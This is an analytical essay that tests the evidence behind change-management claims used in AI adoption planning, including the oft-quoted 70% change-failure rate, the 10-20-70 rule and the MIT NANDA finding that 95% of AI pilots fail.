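# How well supported are the change-management claims used in AI transition planning?

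## What the claims say and how the evidence for them is judged

Change management is planned activity meant to move an organisation and its staff from one way of working to another. It usually involves training, repeated communication, visible backing from senior managers and an attempt to find out why staff hold back. Consultants and business-school professors have turned these practices into frameworks (named sets of steps or stages), which managers have used for restructurings, new software and much else. The same frameworks now appear in AI transition planning, meaning the plans that firms and governments make for adopting AI and handling its effects on workers. Some of these plans cover whole countries. *Spread the benefits*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, pairs wider AI adoption with training for people in and out of work. In the United States, the Special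 Competitive Studies Project, a policy organisation, published *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans* in December 2026. This final report of its task force with the chip maker NVIDIA proposes policies to support workers through disruption.

In December 2025 the UK Department for Business and Trade published a blog post on how it encourages staff to take up new digital tools, including Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot. Chaytor (2025), in *Leading with kindness on digital change, engagement and adoption*, called ADKAR a "robust framework" for the job when combined with a model of how people adopt products. ADKAR, a product of the firm Prosci, takes each employee through awareness, desire, knowledge, ability and reinforcement. Chaytor preferred it to Kurt Lewin's older model of unfreezing, changing and refreezing an organisation, on the ground that digital change never reaches a settled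 state in which to refreeze. That is a reasonable argument, but Chaytor cited no study in which staff guided by ADKAR took up a tool faster, or worked better with it, than staff without it. (The department has since become the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and the Cabinet Office has taken over AI adoption across the civil service, as the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) sets out.)

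The Department for Business and Trade did have its own figures on Copilot. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers 1,000 licences over the last three months of 2024, and its results separate three outcomes that AI plans often treat as one. Adoption means having a tool, and 1,000 staff had one. Use means working with it. In an average week 64% of licence holders opened Copilot at least once, and on an average working day about 30% did. Performance means producing more or better results because of the tool, and the department's analysts found no evidence that the time staff saved had raised productivity. Of the 300 staff whose diaries the analysts could use, 72% were satisfied with Copilot. A framework could therefore achieve high adoption, use and satisfaction without improving performance.

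### Five kinds of claim

Many of the claims that planners borrow from change management sound equally authoritative, yet they need different evidence.

Some claims state a failure rate. *John Kotter on transformational change* (2017), a leadership paper on Sheffield Hallam University's website, says that around 70% of major change efforts fail and attributes the figure to the Harvard professor John Kotter. A writer for the trade news site IT Brief Australia gives about the same share for digital projects that fall short of their objectives. The OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* puts the rate for AI projects above 80%, based on other researchers' estimates. A failure rate is the share of changes or projects that somebody has judged to have failed, so it means little without a definition of failure and a defined population. Suppose that of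 100 projects, 10 are cancelled, 45 finish but miss at least one goal, and 45 meet every goal. The failure rate is 10% if only cancellation counts as failure, and 55% if missing a goal counts too. The rate could also change if only projects that had called in consultants were counted, since troubled projects may be more likely to do so.

Other claims name a cause, and the best-known example is urgency. Kotter (1995), in *Leading Change*, drew on more than 100 companies he had watched over a decade. He reported that well over half of them failed in the first phase, establishing a sense of urgency, and that about 75% of managers must be honestly convinced that business as usual is unacceptable. A later e-book from his consulting firm, Kotter (2018), also lists missing urgency as a consistent factor in failed transformations. Failures alone cannot show that missing urgency was the cause, because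 managers in the successful transformations may have lacked it just as often. A causal claim needs a comparison group to estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the supposed cause. This matters in practice because other experts give nearly opposite advice. Rousseau and ten Have (2022), in *Evidence-based change management*, warn that attempts to create urgency often backfire, because staff who are already overworked have no capacity left for the change.

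Kotter also claimed that change passes through eight steps and that skipping any of them "creates only the illusion of speed". The summary printed with a later reprint of his article adds that successful leaders do the eight things in the right order. Whether every step is necessary and whether the order matters are separate questions, and a company's experience could confirm one claim while refuting the other. To test the order, researchers would have to compare organisations that took the same steps in different sequences. Eight steps allow 40,320 sequences, so nobody will ever test the whole scheme, but an ordinary experiment could test a smaller question, such as whether early pilot projects should come before or after the announcement of a vision. Rousseau and ten Have are less strict about order. They allow steps within a phase to change places and some later steps to come early, but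 hold that a change cannot be made permanent unless it was fully carried out.

A fourth kind of claim is about how to divide a budget. In *AI Adoption in 2024* (2024), Boston Consulting Group (BCG) reported that companies leading in AI put 10% of their resources into algorithms, 20% into technology and 70% into people and processes. By August 2026, BCG was using the same percentages to describe value. *Why Your Organization Needs an AI Hub* (Martin, Ebeling and colleagues, 2026) says that, in the firm's experience, 10% of the value from AI comes from algorithms, 20% from data and 70% from changes to the operating model and ways of working. Testing the spending claim requires records of what companies spent and what they got for it, including companies that split the money differently. The value claim is also hard to test because a technology often pays off only alongside changes in skills,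 processes and management, which economists call complements, and the value they produce together does not divide neatly. If an AI tool alone saves a team two hours a week, a redesigned process alone saves three, and the two together save eleven, then six of those hours come from the combination, and any percentage that credits them to the tool or the process is a convention.

The last kind of claim is an analogy that applies advice for firms to governments or countries. Planners rarely state it outright. In FedScoop's *‘What’s our AI strategy?’ is the wrong question for agency leaders* (2025), Gaurav Gupta, a managing director at Kotter's firm, told officials in charge of the US government's AI Action Plan to start with people and engage employees as partners. A federal agency resembles a firm in having staff, managers and a payroll, but a national plan also has to reach small businesses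 that take no instructions from a ministry, and workers who have lost their jobs and have no employer to train them. Evidence for the analogy would have to come from programmes at that scale or show that the advice works without an employer's authority.

### What makes a comparison fair

To see how researchers look for a cause, suppose a firm has 40 customer-service teams and trains 20 of them to use an AI tool. Before the training, staff in every team close about 20 cases a week each. Three months later, staff in the trained teams close 24, and their manager credits the training with the four extra cases. But staff in the untrained teams now close 22, because the firm simplified its forms in the meantime. Researchers would use that 22 to estimate the counterfactual, which is how many cases the trained staff would have closed without the training. By that estimate, the training added two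 cases a week per person.

The estimate holds only if the two sets of teams were alike at the start. If the firm trained the teams that asked for it, it probably picked the keener ones, which might have done better anyway. A study's internal validity is how well its design can show that the intervention, and nothing else, caused the result. The most reliable way to raise it is a randomised trial, which assigns people, teams or firms by chance to the intervention or to a comparison group. When the firm draws its 20 teams by lot, keenness, good managers and differences that nobody thought to measure tend to spread evenly across both groups. Trials can still go wrong if trained staff pass on tips to the comparison group, which narrows the gap, or if struggling teams stop reporting their figures.

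Often nobody draws lots, but a rule divides teams much as a lottery would. Suppose the training company could send instructors only to offices north of a river, for reasons unrelated to how good the teams were. Comparing offices on either side would be a natural experiment, a study that uses a rule or event outside the researchers' control to form comparable groups. Its weakness is that it assumes teams on the two sides don't differ in any other way that matters.

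Another firm might run the same test but measure customer ratings instead of cases. To compare the two results, researchers express each effect in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely results spread around their average. If output across the teams has an SD of four cases, a gain of two cases is 0.5 SD. With the usual bell-shaped spread, that would lift an average team above about 69% of the untrained ones. This is a large effect, but with only 20 teams on each side, chance could have changed the result considerably. The plausible range for the true effect runs from about half a case fewer to four and a half cases more, so even in this fair trial, the training may have done nothing.

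Reviews of many studies help with that problem. In a systematic review, researchers search for all the studies on a question using stated rules and assess the quality of each. A meta-analysis also pools their numbers. Pooling ten trials like the invented one would narrow the range to about 1.2 to 2.8 extra cases, if the training worked equally well in all of them. Pooling does not correct weak designs, so ten studies of volunteers would give a more precise figure with the same bias.

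Two government evaluations of Copilot are open to this bias. In the Australian government's trial, 75% of participants who had three or more forms of training felt confident using the tool, 28 percentage points more than those who had one form, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings*. The training may have built confidence, or confident people may have signed up for more of it. Feeling confident is also not the same as performing well. At the UK Department for Business and Trade, staff who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves Copilot were more satisfied than those who had spent less, while hours in the department's own sessions showed almost no link with satisfaction. The department concluded that self-led training was more effective at raising satisfaction. But staff chose their own hours, and people who like a tool tend to spend more time learning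 it.

The department openly described its work as "evidence-without-a-counterfactual", and it collected nothing from participants before the pilot began. Volunteers took about 70% of the licences, and the analysts allocated the rest by random draw within grades and directorates. If they had asked staff who missed out in that draw the same questions about work and output, they would have had a randomised trial. Instead they asked six non-users about their attitudes and watched five others do set tasks. For *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), from the larger Department for Work and Pensions, analysts surveyed Copilot users and a comparison group and applied econometric methods to the results. This provides a counterfactual, but without random assignment it depends on statistics to make the two groups comparable.

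### Why experience teaches change managers little

Experience of leading change is a limited guide to what works, though an experienced manager may feel no need for other evidence. Rousseau and ten Have compare the manager with an orthopaedic surgeon, who performs about a dozen operations a week, follows clinical guidelines, and learns how each patient fared on a ward round or at the next appointment. The change manager oversees two or three changes a year. At those rates, a manager needs roughly twenty years to see as many cases as the surgeon sees in a month, and the cases differ far more from one another. One year may bring a new pay scheme and the next a merger of two departments.

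The other difficulty is feedback. The results of a change can take months or years to appear, and by then the market has moved or the sponsor has left, so nobody can say with confidence what caused them. Performance sometimes falls after an organisation adopts a technology and rises later, a pattern economists call a J-curve, so a manager who judges the project at its low point will draw the wrong conclusion. AI makes the problem worse because a supplier may replace the model before the results of the first rollout are in. Rousseau and ten Have add that managers seldom act systematically enough to work out afterwards why they got the results they did.

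A large number of cases doesn't make up for the lack of a comparison. This limits the evidence from consultants, who see more changes than any single manager, and from Kotter, whose 100 companies are a far larger sample than most executives will ever have. Kotter also knew how each company had fared when he identified its errors, and an observer who knows that a transformation collapsed can easily remember its managers as complacent. Rousseau and ten Have find little empirical evidence either way about the value of consultants in change management. They advise clients to ask for proof, preferably before-and-after measurements with a control group. This advice also applies to Steven ten Have's own consulting firm.

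The two authors still count experience as one of four sources of evidence, along with scientific studies, an organisation's own data and the views of the people affected. A manager who has seen a rollout fail knows things about that workplace that no trial will reveal. But that knowledge is about one workplace, and the claims in AI plans are general.

### Four grades for the claims

The claims fall into four grades according to the evidence behind them:

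- Supported: several sound studies back the claim.
- Contested: sound studies disagree, or the effect depends on context.
- Untested: nobody has studied the claim properly.
- Folklore: people repeat the claim without evidence that anyone can trace, or against the evidence that exists.

Different kinds of claim need different evidence. A failure rate requires an honest count of failures in a defined set of projects, and a randomised trial would add nothing. To support a claim about the effect of urgency, a study has to compare projects that differ in urgency. A survey of executives who believe in urgency doesn't do this, even if it has a thousand respondents.

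A grade applies only to the claim as worded. "Training makes staff more confident with AI" and "training makes staff more productive with AI" may deserve different grades, and a claim with good support from hospital wards can still be untested for AI tools or for a national programme. A claim graded as folklore may still be true. The grade means only that nobody who repeats the claim has given planners a reason to rely on it.

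## The claim that 70 per cent of changes fail

The claim that 70% of changes fail is the best-known candidate for the folklore grade. In StrategyU's *Do 70% of change initiatives really fail?*, a former BCG consultant recalls putting it on many slides because it was part of the standard pitch at BCG and its rival McKinsey. Mark Hughes, an academic at Brighton Business School, traced the figure through five prominent publications from between 1993 and 2009. The publications covered different subjects, and none was based on tracking a set of changes and counting the failures.

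### The five sources

The earliest source concerns re-engineering, the practice of redesigning a company's processes from scratch. In *Reengineering the Corporation* (1993), Michael Hammer and James Champy gave an "unscientific estimate" that 50% to 70% of organisations that tried it did not achieve the dramatic results they intended. The estimate covered only re-engineering, and it set a high bar, since a company that aimed to halve its costs but cut them by only a third would count as falling short. Two years later Hammer complained that people had distorted the remark into a rule, and wrote that "there is no inherent success or failure rate for reengineering."

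Michael Beer and Nitin Nohria, professors at Harvard Business School, made a much wider claim in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2000: "The brutal fact is that about 70% of all change initiatives fail." They cited neither data nor earlier research. The magazine *The Public Manager* (2015) repeated the figure to government managers as fact, and said Beer and Nohria had in mind new technology, downsizing, restructuring and attempts to change a company's culture. Beer and Nohria also published a book of papers in 2000 from a conference of leading change scholars, but no contributor gave evidence for the figure, and Beer wrote there of "the paucity of knowledge about change".

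Kotter adopted the figure after his 1995 article, in which he wrote that a few of the companies he had watched had been very successful, a few had been "utter failures", and most fell in between, tilting towards the low end. By 2008, in *A Sense of Urgency*, he estimated that more than 70% of needed change fails, counting changes that never start, never finish, or finish "over budget, late and with initial aspirations unmet". The StrategyU blogger takes this to mean that any late project has failed, but Kotter's "and" seems to mean that a finished project must have all three faults to count. Because the estimate covers all needed change, checking it would require a list of every change that organisations needed but never began, which nobody has.

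Also in 2008, three consultants at Bain wrote that "with each survey, 70 per cent of change initiatives still fail". Hughes followed their references to a 2002 article that opens with the same percentage and cites Beer and Nohria for it, although the phrase "with each survey" suggests repeated measurements.

The last source is a 2009 paper by two McKinsey consultants, Scott Keller and Carolyn Aiken. *The irrational side of change management*, a McKinsey Quarterly article on the same theme, credited Kotter's book *Leading Change* with research showing that only 30% of change programmes succeed. It added that McKinsey's own 2008 survey of 3,199 executives had found the same. Kotter's figure was his impression of companies he had observed, and McKinsey's came from a poll with its own definition of success, though a reader would take them for two independent studies in agreement.

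### Hughes's audit and what happened to it

Hughes (2011), in *Do 70 per cent of all organizational change initiatives really fail?*, concluded that there is "no valid and reliable empirical evidence" for the figure, and Steven ten Have and colleagues later concluded the same. The claim is therefore unsupported as a statement about organisational change in general, though Hughes did not show that the true rate is lower.

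The nearest thing to support for the 70% claim is a 2002 review by Martin Smith, which came out too late to be Beer and Nohria's source. It covered 49 published studies with more than 40,000 respondents in total, as McKinsey consultants recount in O'Reilly's *The Science of Change*. In *Time to kill the phantom 70% failure rate?*, the change consultant Gail Severini (2013) reports that Smith's failure rates included 54% for restructuring and 81% for culture change, and that one can derive a median of 70% from them. But Smith pooled surveys, so the median depends on how each one defined success. And if the rates for restructuring and culture change really differ by 27 points, a single rate for "change" misleads the managers of both. Severini also cites a 2013 Economist Intelligence Unit survey in which 587 senior executives put the share of unsuccessful strategic initiatives at 44%.

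Hughes also doubted that change has a true failure rate. Organisations run many changes at once, and in one survey he cited, 67% of managers agreed that overlapping initiatives make it impossible to evaluate any of them effectively. The people involved can also misjudge the results. A study of restructuring at 11 American hospitals found that employees sometimes believed cost and quality had got worse when both had improved. Assessments also depend on when they are made. In 1984 *BusinessWeek* judged that a third of the companies praised two years earlier in *In Search of Excellence* were failing, but in 2002 a writer in *Forbes* found that the group as a whole had easily beaten the stock market.

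These objections are strong against a universal rate but weaker against a narrow one, such as the share of a hospital group's software projects that finished within budget last year, where the population and the test of success are both clear.

A decade later the figure was still in circulation, and Hughes (2022), in *Reflections*, tried to explain why. Hughes starts with American business in the late 1970s and 1980s, when Japanese competition had shaken confidence in managers. The head of United Technologies paid for a newspaper advertisement headed "let's get rid of management", and the billionaire Ross Perot called for leadership. Between 1990 and 2000 the *Harvard Business Review* ran three influential articles, including Kotter's and Beer and Nohria's, with titles or opening lines about change failing. Hughes argues that each article blamed the way managers handled change and offered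 leaders as the cure. In this account, talk of failure lasted because it created a demand for leadership, which business schools and consultants were glad to supply. Hughes presents this interpretation as one history among others. The timing fits, but a shocking percentage is also a good way to open an article, even for writers with no commercial interest in leadership.

Hughes has firmer evidence of how carelessly scholars cite the number. In 2021 the guest editors of a special issue of *Human Relations* cited his 2011 paper four times, once to support the statement that "the majority of change initiatives fail in some way". Hughes asked for a correction, and the journal refused on the ground that readers can always interpret a paper in several ways. He is not a neutral witness, because he had unsuccessfully submitted a paper to the same special issue. But he quotes two of the passages,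 and they do cite him for the claim he had found no evidence for.

### What "one in three succeeds" means

The definition of failure alone can produce a 70% failure rate. Suppose a researcher follows 100 projects, of which 30 meet all their goals, 40 meet some and 30 meet none. If missing any goal counts as failure, the failure rate is 70%. If only meeting no goals counts, it is 30%. The date of measurement can also change the rate. If 15 of the 40 partly successful projects reach their remaining goals a year later, the rate under the stricter definition drops from 70% to 55%. Including 50 changes that somebody thought necessary but nobody launched, an approach similar to Kotter's, would raise the original 70% to 80%, because 120 of 150 changes would then count as failures.

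McKinsey's *Creating organizational transformations* (2008) asked executives to rate a recent transformation at their own company as not at all, somewhat, very or extremely successful. Its headline that a third succeed counts only the top two ratings. In one of the survey's exhibits, 1,000 executives chose those two, 1,519 chose "somewhat successful" and 144, only about one in twenty, chose "not successful at all". These raw counts do not match the headline exactly because McKinsey weighted its published percentages by the size of each country's economy.

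Bain's *Soul Searching* reported on a 2018 survey of 426 leaders, 12% of whom had reached their full targets. Another 68% had achieved more than half of their goals, and 20% had missed by a wide margin. The consultants wrote that transformations "rarely fail outright". In 2024, Bain published a new survey under the title *88% of business transformations fail to achieve their original ambitions*. A business book in O'Reilly's catalogue, using an earlier Bain survey, opens with the unqualified claim that "88% of change initiatives fail".

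In June 2026 the consulting firm Oliver Wyman published *Why business transformations fall short in emerging markets*, which covers India, the Middle East and Africa. The firm reported that 6% of organisations fully achieved their objectives and another 43% achieved most of them. The table shows how much the failure rate in each survey depends on whether partial successes count as failures.

| Survey | Full or high success | Partial success | The rest | Failure rate if partial success counts as failure | Failure rate if it does not |
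|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 2008 (raw counts) | 38% | 57% | 5% | 62% | 5% |
| Bain, 2018 | 12% | 68% | 20% | 88% | 20% |
| Oliver Wyman, 2026 | 6% | 43% | 51% | 94% | 51% |

The wording of the test has also changed. By 2015 McKinsey counted a transformation as successful only if it had both improved performance and prepared the organisation to sustain the improvement. On that test, 26% of respondents reported success, according to *Losing from day one*, a McKinsey page that collects several of its surveys. Respondents described the transformation they knew best, so the percentages are shares of executives, not of transformations.

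Reported failure rates depend on who answers the survey as well as on what it asks. In the 2015 survey, senior leaders were 2.5 times as likely as other employees to call their company's transformation a success. *88% Of Leaders Are Confident Their Reorganization Will Deliver* (Georgia CEO, 2026) reports a similar gap in expectations from a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 executives and employees who had been through a reorganisation. Among leaders, 88% believed the new structure would achieve its goals, compared with 36% of the employees working in it. A survey that reached more front-line staff would probably have reported a higher failure rate for the same changes.

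### Two hundred cases, most of them successes

The strongest candidate for refuting the 70% figure is the set of 200 cases in *Factors Contributing to Organizational Change Success or Failure* (Jones, Firth and colleagues, 2019). Each case comes from a 6,000-word essay by a working manager or HR professional taking a postgraduate course at a UK business school. The students described a change at work that they had led, supported or been on the receiving end of, and said whether it had succeeded. They judged 145 of the changes (72.5%) successful, with almost no difference between private companies and the public sector.

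The cases also provide evidence about Kotter's eight steps, which the assignment required every student to discuss. Only 25 essays reported that the organisation had applied all eight. Even if all 25 of those changes succeeded, at least 120 others succeeded without applying every step. Some successful changes used none of the steps, and some that used them failed. These results count against the idea that all eight are necessary. They cannot show whether the steps help, because a change that follows them may still be more likely to succeed than one that doesn't.

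Jones and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. They gave the students no criteria for success. People who had worked hard on a change may have judged it kindly or been loyal to their employer, and some may have hoped that a success story would earn a better mark, although lecturers had told them to be critical. The researchers also left out essays that scored below 50%. Their 72.5% is therefore not a general success rate, just as 70% is not a general failure rate. The study does show that asking different people a different question can produce almost the opposite result.

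Collecting more published cases would not solve the problem either, because somebody has to choose which changes to write about. Imagine 1,000 changes of which 300 fail. If writers cover one failure in five but only one success in ten, they will publish 60 failures and 70 successes, so 46% of the published cases will be failures although the true rate is 30%. Dramatic collapses attract more coverage than, say, a payroll upgrade that worked. InformIT's *Failed Change*, a book chapter on the subject, calls the 70% statistic "neither true nor useful", but opens with a list of disasters that includes the NHS computer system the UK government scrapped after a decade. Company case studies and conference talks probably lean the other way, since firms prefer to publicise their successes.

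### Measuring results against a plan

A better measure compares a project's results with what the organisation wrote down before the work began. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier (2011) compared the budgets and expected benefits of 1,471 IT projects, most of them at American public agencies, with what the projects cost and delivered. The average cost overrun was 27%, but one project in six overran its budget by an average of 200% and its schedule by almost 70%. This implies that the other five in six came in, on average, slightly under budget.

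A failure rate would not show this pattern. If most projects finish close to budget and a few cost three times as much as planned, the manager's main worry should be whether the organisation could survive one of the expensive ones. Flyvbjerg and Budzier suggested asking whether the company could absorb a 400% overrun on its biggest technology project. Their data cover IT projects whose owners kept records, so the numbers do not carry over to mergers or culture change.

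Judging projects against their plans can also mislead, as critics of the CHAOS reports have shown. The Standish Group, an American research firm, has published these reports on software projects since 1994, and they are probably the most-quoted source on IT failure. Standish counted a project as successful only if it finished on time and on budget with all the features first specified. By this definition, 16 per cent of projects in the first report succeeded. In *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef (2010) objected that this measures how well people estimate, and only in one direction. A department that pads its budgets will look successful, while one that estimates realistically will go over budget about half the time and look like a failure. They applied the definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects and found that the resulting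 success rates misrepresented the quality of the forecasts.

The 1994 report also gave an average cost overrun of 189%. In *How large are software cost overruns?*, Magne Jørgensen and Kjetil Moløkken-Østvold (2006) found this far higher than the figures in other surveys of the period. They concluded that it was probably much too high to represent typical projects, and that Standish's sampling may have favoured failures.

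Comparing companies with their competitors avoids the problem of padded plans. *The Transformation Paradox* (Seppä, Ellmer and colleagues, 2025) used financial records from about 1,700 transformations at large companies between 2004 and 2020. It identified a transformation by restructuring costs above 0.5% of sales, and called it successful if, over five years, the company's growth sped up relative to its industry and its shareholders earned more than the industry median. About one-third succeeded. This is much better evidence than an executive's opinion, but the sample contained only companies that had restructured, so it can't show how many would have met both conditions anyway. Any company has roughly an even chance of beating its industry's median return, and roughly an even chance of speeding up its growth relative to its peers. If the two were unrelated, a quarter of companies would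 do both without transforming anything, and the share would be higher if faster growth lifts returns. So one-third may be close to what companies would have achieved without restructuring.

### The figure as a warning

Some people who accept all this still defend the number. The StrategyU blogger concludes that somebody made it up, but that change is hard and between half and two-thirds of transformations disappoint by most definitions. On this view, 70% is a rough but useful warning to executives who think announcing a plan is enough to make it happen. This defence has some merit, because the surveys consistently show that organisations seldom get everything they wanted, and overconfidence does cause bad projects.

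As a warning, the 70 per cent figure doesn't help a manager decide what to do, because it doesn't distinguish risky projects from safe ones. It also gives no reason to cancel a project, since a £1 million project with a 30 per cent chance of returning £5 million is still worth doing for an organisation that can afford the loss. But it does encourage managers to buy help from whoever is quoting it. Severini, who sold change services for a living, describes fear as a standard sales technique and admits to having used it habitually.

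The 70 per cent figure may even do harm by making a missed goal look like a failure, because the easiest way to avoid missing goals is to set low ones. In a review of 15 transformations, McKinsey found that companies delivered on average 2.7 times the value their senior executives had initially thought possible. A company that had stopped at its executives' first estimate would have met its target but given up more than half the gain.

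Severini suggests asking instead what happened the last few times the organisation tried something similar. A department planning an AI rollout could look up its last ten software projects and compare each one's cost, completion date and results with what the department had approved. Ten projects are too few for a precise rate, and older software may be a poor guide to AI, but the department would at least know what it had counted. If it has no such records, it can start keeping them with the AI project.

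## Failure rates quoted for AI projects, and the 10-20-70 rule

The best-known failure rate for AI is 95%, a figure from Project NANDA, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In August 2025, Estrada (2025) told finance chiefs in *MIT report*, a *Fortune* newsletter, that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Generative AI produces text, images or code, and a pilot is a small trial that a company runs before deciding whether to roll out a tool. *Forbes* and *Inc.* ran similar headlines, and investors were alarmed.

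### Where the 95% comes from

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) drew on interviews at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, all carried out between January and June 2025. Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) described a larger sample of 150 executives interviewed and 350 employees surveyed.

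The 95% applies to task-specific tools, which a company buys or builds for a job such as reviewing contracts, and not to general chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers charted the share of organisations that had investigated, piloted and successfully implemented each kind. The lower rows of this table show how the success rate changes with the group of organisations used as the base.

| | Task-specific tools | General chatbots |
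|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 60% | 80% |
| Piloted | 20% | 50% |
| Successfully implemented | 5% | 40% |
| Success rate among all organisations | 5% | 40% |
| Success rate among those that investigated | 8% | 50% |
| Success rate among those that ran a pilot | 25% | 80% |

The 5% is therefore a share of all the organisations asked, including those that never piloted a task-specific tool. Out of every 100 organisations, the 95 "failures" are 40 that never looked at such a tool, 40 that looked but ran no pilot, and 15 whose pilots fell short. Among organisations that ran a pilot, the failure rate was 75%, which is still high but lower than 95%.

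Like the headline writers, Challapally and colleagues are inconsistent about what the 5% measures. At different points in the report, they apply it to organisations getting any return at all, pilots "extracting millions in value", custom tools that reach production, and large companies with AI built into their work at scale. The chart supports at most one of these four claims.

The definition of success also changes. A note to the chart defines a task-specific tool as successful if users or executives said it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. A tool that staff use every day to save a few minutes would fail that test. The appendix instead defines success as deployment beyond the pilot with measurable indicators, with returns measured six months after the pilot. The research closed in June 2025, so a pilot that ended after December 2024 could not have had six months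 of results. The researchers acknowledge that six months may be too short for complex systems and may understate success.

Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) objected that the report contains no data to support the 95%. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, made much the same complaint, according to LeadDev's *If 95% of generative AI pilots fail, what's going wrong?* (2025). Their objection goes slightly too far, since the chart shows how the researchers reached the number, but the researchers did leave out the counts behind the percentages. If the base is the 52 organisations they interviewed, about ten had run a pilot and two or three had succeeded, so one more success would have raised the pilot success rate by about ten points. The interviewers also asked executives how many pilots they had launched since January 2024 and how many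 were running at scale. Those answers would have given a true failure rate for pilots, but Challapally and colleagues did not publish the totals.

Two other figures in the report are hard to reconcile with the 5%. Tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, and tools built in-house about 33%. Any mix of the two gives a success rate of at least 33%, which is above both 5% and 25%. The researchers may have used a looser test here, as they admit that definitions of success varied between organisations. Or the two figures may be shares of all deployments rather than success rates, since their column is headed "% of Deployments" and they add up to about 100%.

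NANDA also has a stake in the conclusion. The project, whose name stands for Networked Agents and Decentralized Architecture, develops infrastructure for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Challapally and colleagues concluded that pilots stall because most AI tools neither remember nor learn, and they recommended agents as the remedy. They listed NANDA among the frameworks that would determine which suppliers succeed, and warned that time to act was running out. The only reviewer they named, Pradyumna Chari, is also one of the four authors. Fortune found no sign that NANDA had skewed its results, and the raw answers may well be honest. They suggest that few of these organisations had a task-specific tool producing large gains by mid-2025. It is less certain that chatbots did better, because the stricter test of success applied only to the task-specific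 tools.

### Estimates, surveys and forecasts

The claim that more than 80% of AI projects fail is usually attributed to RAND, an American non-profit research institute. RAND's 2024 report on the causes of failure took the figure from earlier work, as ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* made clear. That work also put the failure rate for AI projects at twice that for other technology projects. For the report, RAND's researchers interviewed 65 AI experts and identified five common causes of failure. Interviews of this kind can show how projects go wrong, but they cannot show how often projects fail.

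The failure rate was presented with more certainty as it was repeated. *Why AI Projects Fail*, from the Milwaukee School of Engineering (MSOE), still called it an estimate. *Prioritize Human Factors*, from SHRM, a professional body for human resources staff, presented it as a RAND statistic. SHRM then added a BCG adviser's remark that success is 70% people and 30% technology, and concluded that HR belongs at the forefront of AI. It also said that the algorithms and data did not explain the failures. According to ITPro, however, some of the causes RAND found were technological.

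Gartner, which sells research and advice to technology buyers, predicted that companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after the proof of concept (an early test that an idea can work) by the end of 2025, according to MSOE. That date has passed, but checking the forecast would require a list of projects and their outcomes. The closest evidence is a 2025 survey by S&P Global, which sells financial data and market research. Fortune reported that the survey found companies had abandoned 42% of their generative AI pilots, which would make Gartner's forecast correct by a wide margin.

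The S&P Global result is also quoted as 42% of companies having abandoned most of their AI initiatives. This version is weaker evidence. If every company ran the same number of initiatives, it shows only that they abandoned at least 21% of them, because "most" could mean just over half and the other companies might have abandoned none. The true share is probably much higher, so Gartner's forecast probably came true. But abandoning a project is not always a failure. A company that pilots five tools to choose one will abandon 80% of its pilots and may be happy with the result.

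Gartner later forecast that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value and weak risk controls. PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption* correctly reported this as a prediction. Nobody can check it for another year, and planners who quote it as a current failure rate are mistaken.

Two consulting firms have published figures that appear to support the 95% figure. Capgemini found in 2023 that 88% of AI pilots never reached production, according to Fortune. BCG's *The Widening AI Value Gap* (2025) covered more than 1,250 firms and found that 5% were achieving value from AI at scale. This doesn't replicate NANDA's 5%, because BCG used a different test. BCG also reported that another 35% of firms were seeing some returns, so on a lenient count 40% were succeeding.

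| Figure | Kind of number | What it counts | Interest of the organisation behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% fail | Interviews and a survey | All organisations asked, most of which never piloted a task-specific tool | NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents |
| 88% never reach production | Published finding, reported second-hand | AI pilots | Capgemini sells AI consulting |
| Over 80% fail | Estimate that RAND repeated | AI projects | RAND is a non-profit with no rollout services to sell |
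| 60% get no material value | Survey | Firms | BCG sells AI transformation projects |
| 42% abandoned | Survey | Pilots or companies, depending on the version | S&P Global sells market research |
| Over 40% cancelled by end of 2027 | Forecast | Agentic AI projects | Gartner sells advice to technology buyers |
| At least 30% abandoned by end of 2025 | Forecast | Generative AI projects after proof of concept | Gartner sells advice to technology buyers |

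### Why "no profit effect yet" is not failure

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) measures profit rather than failure. It reports a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted in May and June 2026. Of these, 37% attributed at least some of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. Only 6% were "high performers", who attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its impact significant. Over the same year, the share of respondents whose organisations were scaling AI across the business rose from 38% to 44%.

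The 63% of respondents not counted in the 37% would include people who didn't know and people whose companies' AI projects were paying off on a scale too small to see in the accounts, so 63% is not a failure rate. Suppose a company with an operating profit of £100 million spends £200,000 on an AI tool for its claims department, and the tool saves £1 million a year. The project pays for itself in under three months. But it adds only about 1% to a profit that might rise or fall by 10% in any year because of energy prices or a lost customer, so a finance director couldn't see its effect in the company's total profit.

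Many respondents were also badly placed to judge AI's effect on company profit. Among those who used AI in their own work, more than a quarter were middle managers or staff without management duties, and few people at those levels can tell what affects company profit. Respondents found savings easier to identify in individual departments. About four in ten of those whose organisations used AI in supply chain management reported lower costs there, mostly by 10% or less. Some respondents who saw no effect on company profit still reported departmental gains. Departmental savings may not raise company profit if staff spend the freed time on work that brings in no money, or if AI costs rise elsewhere. Some benefits, such as better service, may reach customers without raising profit, and gains from a new technology can take years to arrive.

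A manager can use these arguments to excuse any project indefinitely, unless the organisation wrote down a measure and a date before the work began.

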